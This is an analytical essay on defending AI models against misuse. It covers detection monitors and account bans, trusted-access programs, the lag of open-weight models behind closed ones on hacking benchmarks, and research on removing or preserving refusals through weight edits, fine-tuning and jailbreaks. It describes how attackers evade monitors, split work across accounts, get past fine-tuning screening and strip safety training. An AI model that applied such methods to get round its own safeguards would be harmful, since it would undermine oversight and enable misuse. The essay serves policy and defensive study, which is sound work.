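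The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize a harmful query when they read it. If they recognize only one in five, a 5% chance of a flag becomes a 1% chance of detection, and P falls from 99.4% to 63%.

The weakest assumption is that the misses are independent. An attacker who has learned to evade the monitors can use the same method for every query. Suppose 5% of attackers are careless and set off the monitors every time, while the other 95% have learned to avoid them completely. The average detection rate is still 5%, but P is now also 5%, whether the attack takes 100 queries or 10,000. To know how well its monitoring works, a company has to measure how often one attacker can get a whole series of queries through.

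The best attack in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* got past Anthropic's classifiers at least 92% of the time. If 8% of prompts still triggered an alarm, independently of one another, 100 queries would almost certainly expose the attacker. If none did, sending more queries would not raise the risk of detection. A monitor that only alerts a reviewer can be more sensitive than a classifier that blocks the user, because its false positives do less harm. It might therefore detect some attacks that the classifiers missed, unless it has the same blind spots.

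### Whether the monitors need to be robust

Aidan O'Gara, whose post Greenblatt was responding to, replied in the comments that the plan still depended on AI monitors and would cost more or work less well if attackers could fool them. A company could avoid this problem only by having people read every query. O'Gara estimated that checking all of Google's roughly three trillion searches a year, at a cent each, would cost $30 billion, compared with $162 billion in search revenue. He doubted that existing AI screening could replace much of this human review, because attacks on detection systems in research often succeeded 50% or even 100% of the time.

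Greenblatt agreed that robust monitors would help considerably, but thought the robustness of Claude 2 was probably enough. He expected that the attackers behind those success rates had been able to try repeatedly and see what worked. Under his plan, attackers would face several different monitors and be banned if they failed. He said a realistic test could prove him wrong if testers kept getting through and nobody could find a sufficient countermeasure.

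O'Gara accepted the point about repeated attempts, but noted that others had achieved similar success rates against models with several layers of defense, such as Claude. As far as he knew, Anthropic did not then ban users for attempting misuse, so this part of the plan, which would probably help a lot, was untested. He thought Claude 2 could probably detect 5% of harmful queries while flagging only 0.1% of harmless ones. But he worried that attacks would improve, especially on models that accept images, until they evaded monitors more than 95% of the time, putting p below 5%. Greenblatt replied that some monitors could ignore the images and read only the model's text.

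By then they mostly disagreed about how robust the monitors needed to be. O'Gara was right that the plan needs some robustness, but a monitor that has to detect only 5% is held to a far lower standard than a filter. Bans and robustness also strengthen each other, because the longer an attacker has to search for a jailbreak, the more time the company has to notice, unless the attacker can do most of the searching on a copy of the system.

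Human review of 0.1% of queries is affordable. A customer who sends 300 queries a month would generate about one review every three months. If each review took an expert ten minutes at $60 an hour, the cost would average $3 per customer per month. That would be a large part of a $20 subscription, but easy to recover from customers who pay extra for a specialist service.

### What the model cannot see

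The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that even perfect resistance to jailbreaks would leave much misuse possible, because attackers don't need to ask for anything forbidden. For example, a phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harmful content is in the attachment, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email would be to have it refuse to write any emails.

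Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biology, where most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. Someone spreading disinformation can likewise ask for accurate news summaries and add misleading context afterwards. They cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media did 50 times as much as false content to increase vaccine hesitancy. Because an innocent-looking request takes almost no effort, making jailbreaks harder doesn't affect attackers who can get what they need that way.

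Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses where attackers use the model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious links can stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. They think models should still refuse to produce content that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. They also see an advantage in closed models, because a company can review hundreds of past queries from one account and sometimes compare them with an attack that has already happened. But developers had published very little about how well this worked.

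Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it. This seems right, though the balance depends on the kind of misuse. A refusal does little to stop phishing, because the request looks harmless and a person could write the email anyway. It does more when the model's advice is hard to find elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2024 that bioterrorists could easily find the information online and would struggle mainly with the practical work, but Anthropic now believes that Fable 5 can give operational support with some complex biological tasks.

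Missing context is a problem for Greenblatt's human reviewers as well as for classifiers, though identity checks supply some of it.

### Trusted access in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now use many of the measures Greenblatt proposed, mostly to decide who may use a model with looser safeguards. OpenAI launched its cybersecurity program in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now called Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October.

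| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individual approval covers one person |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on an organization's own systems, exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; review involves the US government |
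| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response | Standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized attacks, exploit development | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI's process also includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since October 1, OpenAI has also required individual users to have a physical security key. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence such as professional accreditation or credit for finding a software flaw, and the organization must attest that it runs background checks.

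Some safeguards still apply to approved users. Anthropic prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and keeps its biology safeguards in place for approved security professionals. By default, it also keeps these professionals' data and has people review automated safety flags. OpenAI leaves the looser settings off until an approved user or administrator turns them on, and forbids customers to resell their access.

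OpenAI has a separate restricted model for biology that resembles Greenblatt's endpoint. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) announced it in April for approved US companies, and OpenAI opened it to eligible organizations worldwide in September. These organizations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit and have their own controls against misuse. But OpenAI also offers a free plug-in that helps researchers use its ordinary models for biology. Those models evidently know a good deal of biology, so jailbreaking one could still help an attacker. Greenblatt wanted to prevent this by leaving that knowledge out of ordinary models.

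OpenAI has also gone further on identity verification than Greenblatt thought might be possible for a main service. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* describes the company's requirement that organizations verify their identity before using its newest models.

Some honest users can get access quickly. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours, under an earlier version of the program. The newsletter had the impression that Anthropic favored people with published work linked to a particular organization. A capable beginner may have no published work or affiliation. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has delayed Red Team decisions.

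Other legitimate users may not qualify. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organization to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Yet OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate researchers. The published rules of the two cybersecurity programs don't include figures for how many people have access or how many have abused it, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the vetting works.

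### Where identity checks and bans can fail

An attacker who opens an account with someone else's identity documents loses little when the company closes it, and the police get the wrong name. OpenAI's security keys protect against criminals taking over an approved user's account, but they don't help if the company approved the wrong person. Even a genuine passport doesn't reveal what its owner intends. Researchers whom Anthropic cut off over possible weapons work had bypassed its geographic restrictions and hidden their purpose, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

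Banks face similar problems, and they also monitor customers after checking their documents. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programs to bank rules that require extra scrutiny of high-risk customers. Helton finds it unclear whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from legal liability.

Splitting a project across several accounts weakens Greenblatt's calculation further. At p = 5%, the monitors still flag about five of 100 harmful queries, but if reviewers can't connect the accounts, the attacker loses only one account each time. An attacker who sends n harmful queries therefore loses about np accounts, or five in this example. Five accounts are easy to get if each requires only an email address, but five convincing false identities are much harder to obtain. A criminal operation that needs 100,000 queries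 would lose about 100 accounts even at p = 0.1%. Identity checks may therefore do more against large-scale cybercrime than against a small biology project, although Greenblatt thought they would be harder to introduce for cybercrime.

Splitting the work also removes some of the context that reviewers need. Each account may look harmless on its own, even if the accounts would look suspicious together. If the attacker divides the work between competing companies, none of them has the whole record.

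Harm can also occur before the company acts. In Greenblatt's example, the company has to report the attacker before the hundredth query. A person who asks questions over several weeks gives the company time to do this, but an automated agent could send 100 queries before a reviewer has read the first flag. Greenblatt suggests pausing the accounts of users with many flagged queries until someone has reviewed the queries. This would also interrupt some honest researchers, and those with urgent work might move to a less strict competitor.

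Catching misuse late still helps in biology if the attackers have months of laboratory work ahead, because the police may be able to stop them. In cybercrime, the intruder may already have stolen the data, so a ban protects only later victims. This weakens Greenblatt's case for tolerating more misses in cybercrime. Classifiers that block a request immediately have an advantage when harm could follow within minutes.

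Monitoring also reduces honest users' privacy. If reviewers read 0.1% of queries, chosen at random, a person who sent 300 a month would have about a 26% chance of having at least one read. In practice, reviewers would read far more queries from virologists and security researchers than from most other people. Greenblatt recognized that privacy concerns might prevent companies from monitoring their main service. He thought companies should teach users not to expect privacy from powerful models, just as people don't expect it when they email a contractor.

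Reviewers can't go back over an account's earlier queries to find a pattern if nobody keeps the data, and many businesses had arranged for AI companies to store none of theirs. According to IntuitionLabs' *Zero Data Retention for Claude and Anthropic*, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, even for customers with such arrangements. It has since exempted some organizations, which can also use Anthropic's verification program without data retention. The company plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control.

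A customer who rejects these conditions can run an open-weight model privately, and so can an attacker. Greenblatt acknowledges that his measures do nothing to prevent misuse of such models.

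## The case that downloadable models make jailbreak resistance irrelevant

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the US and four allies warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated.

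Uren argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires one of the most capable AI models. An independent evaluation found that Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was competitive on structured security tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, closed models released at most about two months earlier. Kimi was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren also thinks that an unskilled hacker who used those two closed models to help break into at least 14 companies could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines.

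The safeguards on open-weight models are weak and easy to remove. But Uren warns against overstating the importance of this, because the closed models had hardly hindered the hacker either, since they had no way to determine what the user intended. For this sort of hacking, jailbreaking a closed model and downloading an open one were both easy, so preventing one would still have left the other available.

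Uren therefore wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as strong as Claude Mythos 5 on their own computer, and to worry less about mandatory safeguards and export bans than about securing government and company systems. Uren concedes that in June attackers could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, and that the models mostly helped experts work faster.

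Until an open-weight model matches a closed model's capabilities, the closed model's jailbreak resistance can still be what prevents misuse. The argument therefore depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up, who can run the ones that do, and what defenders do in the meantime.

### The argument applied to terrorism

Terrorists prefer tools that are accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Some skeptics therefore doubt that AI will change terrorism much, but the same preference can be used to argue that an open-weight model without its safeguards is close to an ideal terrorist tool. Such a model arguably has all four qualities, and someone who runs it on private hardware has no account to lose and leaves no logs with an AI company.

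But this argument works only if a single model can be cheap, private and capable enough to be dangerous. The downloadable models closest to the frontier are too large for a home computer, and the ones that fit are weaker. How much protection this gives depends on how quickly small models improve.

### How far open-weight models trail

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares models on 70 narrow security tasks. These range from tasks a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to tasks that need someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which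 was five months older.

The institute also tested whether models could carry out an attack from start to finish on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and because a stall could mean either that a model lacks hacking skill or that it can't sustain a long plan.

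Together, the tests put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. The difference would hardly matter to someone attacking a single company. But a criminal who wanted to make 1,000 full-length attempts would pay about $85,000 with an Opus model and $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far into the network.

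Later in July, the institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. So one month after Uren's article, a model that anyone would soon be able to download could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself, given a foothold inside. The simulation had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

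By December the best open-weight model had improved much. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, performed about as well as June's Claude Mythos 5 on three of them, and neither model completed the hardest one. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run and reports that Kimi never refused.

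In July, the institute cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the sudden jump in hacking ability that closed models made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched it, and open-weight models remained about the same number of months behind closed ones.

Other groups have measured the lag with different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch's hacking index in October to compare Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) did the same for general ability in May. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both kinds of ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated the lag in general ability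 on December 3 from another index.

| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
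| AISI, December | Attacks on simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Amazon Ergo, the best US model | 177 days |

### Why the measurements differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability than in hacking, while Epoch AI's two estimates, which cover different models and dates, suggest a larger gap in hacking. The evidence on which gap is larger is too weak to base a policy on.

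Old tests also make differences between models hard to see. On one set of high-school mathematics problems, CAISI recorded 98.6% for GLM-5.2 and 99.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. On a private test that CAISI wrote, which involves translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Keeping a test private also prevents developers from training on the questions, deliberately or by accident. An index that includes many old tests will tend to make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are.

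The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured, and will be lower just after an open-weight release than just before the next one. Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the open-weight model's score, and counts forward from there. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. This method also ignores closed models that the public can't use, and the lag behind the leading companies' private models would be longer.

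A lag in months also doesn't reveal how much less the open-weight model can do. Researchers often measure ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, using the time a human would need. If that length doubles every D months for closed models, and open-weight models trail by L months, then closed models can complete tasks

2^(L/D)

times as long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a general lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. For hacking, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research put both the lag and the recent doubling time at 5.7 months, which makes the ratio exactly 2. If progress sped up until the length doubled every 2.85 months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 4. A steady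 lag is therefore compatible with a growing difference in what attackers can do with each kind of model.

### Whether the lag holds for the most dangerous abilities

In the summer of 2026, open-weight models were much closer to the frontier at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the software's owner did not intend, and the most serious kind lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models produced exploits of this kind for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, produced none.

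Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 in August show a similar pattern. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On the exploit test it scored 54.4%, well behind Mythos 5 at 78.0%.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. Developers can train a model partly on a stronger model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a competitor who collects Claude's answers will get few answers to such requests. If this is right, jailbreak resistance would keep dangerous answers from rival developers as well as from criminals, and so delay the open-weight model that makes it irrelevant. Uren's argument does not account for this delay.

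Leaving examples of hacking out of the training data may not keep downloadable models from learning to hack. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept the general coding skills. The model still matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Much of the ability an attacker needs probably comes with general programming skill, which no developer will want to leave out.

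The evidence on biology is much thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks as well as hacking. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. CAISI also found that it answered sensitive biological questions more willingly and in more detail than US models did. However, CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. These findings don't show whether an open-weight model can give the operational help with complex biological work that Anthropic believes Fable 5 can.

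### Who can run the largest models

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as belonging to the 3-trillion-parameter class, meaning its weights consist of roughly 3 trillion numbers. Even at half a byte per number, the weights fill 1.5 terabytes. A high-end gaming graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes, so a hobbyist would need 47 cards. Eight of the largest data-center chips could hold the model, but they cost far more than most individuals can afford.

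An attacker can rent such machines instead. UK AISI found costs from about a dollar to $46 for a full-length run, too little to stop a criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars. But renting gives up some of the privacy that makes open-weight models attractive to criminals, because the owner of the machines has payment records and can close the account. Even so, a customer who rents a whole server and installs the model on it reveals much less than one who sends questions to a company's chatbot. Someone could also offer a stripped model as a service from a country that tolerates it, so users would need no hardware or technical skill.

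People who use their own equipment have to wait longer for a model that matches the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier models within a year. So the lag may be 4 to 7 months for a criminal group that can rent a server, but up to a year for a lone terrorist who wants to run the model at home. For that person, a closed chatbot could remain the easiest option for several months after a comparable open-weight model appears, so its jailbreak resistance would still matter.

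Smaller models are shortening this delay as well. In *A year to fix security*, the programmer jyn argues that the release of GLM 5.3-flash gave anyone access to cheap models capable of dangerous hacking. Hardware requirements delay the spread of an ability, especially to people without money or technical help, but they don't stop it.

### What defenders can do with a few months

UK AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. While only closed models have an ability, defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get an open-weight model that can find the same ones. On this view, a safeguard that holds for five months and then becomes irrelevant was still useful, provided that defenders used those months to fix flaws.

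Project Glasswing is the largest attempt to do so. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 together with Claude Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts its budget at over $100 million. Aspen Digital, the technology program of the Aspen Institute, summarizes the results up to May 22. The companies taking part found more than ten thousand flaws in their own software. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, with these results:

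| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model found | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,587 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | About 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not write fixes fast enough. At a rate of 75 fixes every six and a half weeks, maintainers would need more than ten months to fix the 530 flaws they already knew about, longer than any lag measured in 2026. That rate may well have risen, since many reports had only just arrived by May 22. But finding flaws was clearly no longer what held defenders back.

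A well-staffed project can fix bugs much faster. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used early access to Mythos to ship 14 months' worth of security fixes in 30 days. The months of delay help an organization like Mozilla much more than they help a volunteer who maintains a widely used program at weekends.

Even partial progress is useful. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders fix 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month. After a five-month lag they will have fixed about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and after ten months about 65%. Attackers with the new open-weight model would then have fewer flaws to exploit, though still many.

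Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which leaves anyone who has not yet installed the update more exposed than before. Working backward from a fix to an exploit used to take rare expertise. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview produced working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. An open-weight model can now do this too. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

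Many organizations install updates slowly. According to Aspen Digital, attackers now exploit a flaw less than a day after its disclosure on average. The median time to fully deal with a flaw on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited has risen from 32 days to 43. A longer capability lag doesn't help a hospital that never installs the fix. This supports Uren's claim that governments should put more effort into securing systems, but it doesn't mean they should stop guarding models, because hospitals and volunteers are the defenders who most need the extra months a longer lag provides.

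By October there were signs that time was running short. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reconsidered the danger after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". He thought more people were working behind the scenes to fix the internet's software, and that the number of newly found flaws would take a long time to level off.

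In biology, the lag and Uren's alternative both help less. A software company can write a fix once and send it to every user within days, but there is no equivalent for the human body. The COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest ever made, and they still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to their first authorization in Britain. Their developers also knew which virus they were fighting. Governments with a few months' warning that open-weight models are about to become useful to bioterrorists wouldn't know which pathogen someone will choose. They could spend the time on measures that work against many pathogens, such as stocking protective equipment and checking orders of synthetic DNA, but much of this takes years. So if a dangerous biological ability reaches open-weight models five months after closed ones, perfect jailbreak resistance in the closed models will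 only delay most of the risk by those five months.

### If the leading developers stopped releasing weights

The lag depends on the decisions of a few companies, most of them Chinese, and these companies have begun to hesitate to publish their weights. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay in publishing the weights to the risk of cyberattacks. The delay was short, however. The model came out in August, and by mid-October it led open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index.

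Moonshot has stated a more general policy for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot could still publish a model as soon as a closed one has the same cyber capability, so the lag between closed and downloadable models could stay as short as it is now.

Governments could force a longer delay. In July, Uren predicted that the golden age of capable open-weight models was ending, because US officials were threatening sanctions over distillation and China was considering export controls. In October, China published draft rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering flaws. It isn't clear how such rules would apply to a general model that is good at both. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open models and decided against it. Uren's prediction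 has not come true so far, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November and Amazon published those of Ergo on December 1.

If just the Chinese companies stopped releasing open-weight models, Raschka's figures suggest that the general lag would grow from about three months to six, because Ergo would be the best open-weight model. If everyone stopped, the lag would grow by a month every month. Based on Lyptus Research's hacking figures, closed models would after a year handle tasks eight to nine times as long as open-weight models could, up from twice as long. Jailbreak resistance would then be what limits misuse for a growing range of abilities, and for much longer than a few months.

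However, existing open-weight models would remain in circulation, so attackers would keep every ability those models already have. Attackers could also get more out of the models by adding a "harness", software that gives a model tools and memory and organizes its work. Aspen Digital describes security researchers who do this with ordinary models, and the startup Aisle says that widely available models used this way can match or exceed what Mythos found in some open-source software.

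Defenders would also lose something without new open-weight models. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its requests because the evidence consisted of real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Uren reports that this took hours, when it would usually have taken days. Without such models, a company in that position would have to get trusted access before an attack.

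## Whether safeguards survive changes to a model's weights

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can also change it, and its refusals are among the easiest things to change. A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from trillions of tokens of text. The developer teaches it to refuse harmful requests afterwards, with far fewer examples. This later training changes whether the model answers a question but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so an attacker who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier description of such training as a "wrapper" on top of the model's underlying abilities.

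### What it costs to remove refusals

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, made a simple edit to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, without further training. Before the edit, the model answered between 5% and 13% of the harmful requests in three standard sets. Afterward, it answered between 85% and 97%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 68% to 67%.

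Fine-tuning takes longer but is still cheap. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a small open-weight model took an average of 15 minutes on data-center chips, and that as few as ten harmful examples could remove almost all refusals. If such a chip rents for about $3 an hour, 15 minutes on one costs less than a dollar. Fine-tuning the largest models takes far more machines, but only one person has to pay for them, because everyone else can download the altered version.

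Many open-weight models are also easy to jailbreak. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) describe attacking DeepSeek V4-Pro in May 2026 with prompts alone. The model refused every harmful request they made plainly, but three jailbreaks each succeeded at least 98% of the time across requests about weapons, terrorism and hacking. The jailbreaks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time, and the model kept nearly all its ability while jailbroken. Somebody had posted the 15-minute jailbreak on social media for the previous version of the model, and it worked unchanged.

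Someone who has a copy of the weights can either jailbreak the model, which again takes J hours, or tamper with it, which takes T hours. They therefore need only the smaller of the two, min(J, T). Suppose that DeepSeek raised J from 15 minutes to 27 hours, the average that testers needed against Anthropic's original classifiers, and that a skilled person could tamper with the model in five hours. An attacker would then need only five hours, or almost no time if an altered copy were already available. To prevent misuse of a model that people can download, a developer has to raise T as well as J.

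### When the developer runs the training

A customer of a fine-tuning service never holds the weights, so the developer can still intervene. It can screen the training examples, test the altered model before the customer uses it, run classifiers alongside it and close the account. Murphy and colleagues point out that a model offered through such a service would still be vulnerable to attack through fine-tuning even if its developer stopped every prompt-based attack. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat fine-tuning customers as a separate class of attacker from users who can only send queries.

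Murphy and colleagues tested the strongest models that customers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could fine-tune in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI screened the training data, and so did Amazon, which hosted the Claude model. Google's service did not. The researchers got past the screening with jobs that cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours each. They scored the altered models' answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as possible), and models altered with their best method scored close to 1. On MMLU, a test of general ability, three of the four OpenAI models they checked did about as well as before, and GPT-4.1 mini did worse.

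The researchers saw this as an advantage over jailbreaks, which at the time usually made the model less capable. That advantage has shrunk, but an attacker who fine-tunes a model still doesn't have to get each new request past its safety training. The attacker does still have to get past any classifiers around the model.

These models are now far behind the frontier, so the results don't show how well today's screening works, and there is little other public evidence on this. In a review of 120 studies, Zhou and colleagues found that researchers tested defenses on live services less than half as often as they tested attacks. OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning, which will close this route for its own models. Companies that keep offering it could follow the advice of Murphy and colleagues, who want developers to show before release that a model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard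 failed. They think that releasing any model customers can fine-tune amounts to releasing its "evil twin" too.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals last in models with downloadable weights by training the models to resist tampering. In one such defense, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the developer repeatedly simulates a short run of hostile fine-tuning, measures how harmful the resulting model would be, and adjusts the original weights so that a similar run would have less effect.

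A defense called SEAM tries to make hostile fine-tuning ruin the model. Training follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights most reduces the model's errors on a set of examples. Let g₁ be the gradient for harmful examples and g₂ the gradient for ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model to make

cos(g₁, g₂)

as low as possible. This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Near −1, each step that makes the model better at harmful tasks makes it worse at ordinary ones.

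Both defenses are designed for an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Kuo and colleagues instead tried two well-known attacks that need no further training. The table shows the results of the more effective attack against Llama 3.1 8B on one set of harmful requests, along with each model's general knowledge before any attack.

| Defense | Harmful requests answered, no attack | Harmful requests answered after the attack | MMLU score before the attack |
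|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training only | 13% | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% |

TAR held up much better than SEAM here, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by about 20 points before any attack. Few developers would release a model with that much damage. TAR's protection was also inconsistent. In a second experiment with the same base model and the same set of requests, the attack succeeded against TAR 83% of the time, so the result evidently depends heavily on how the developer does the training.

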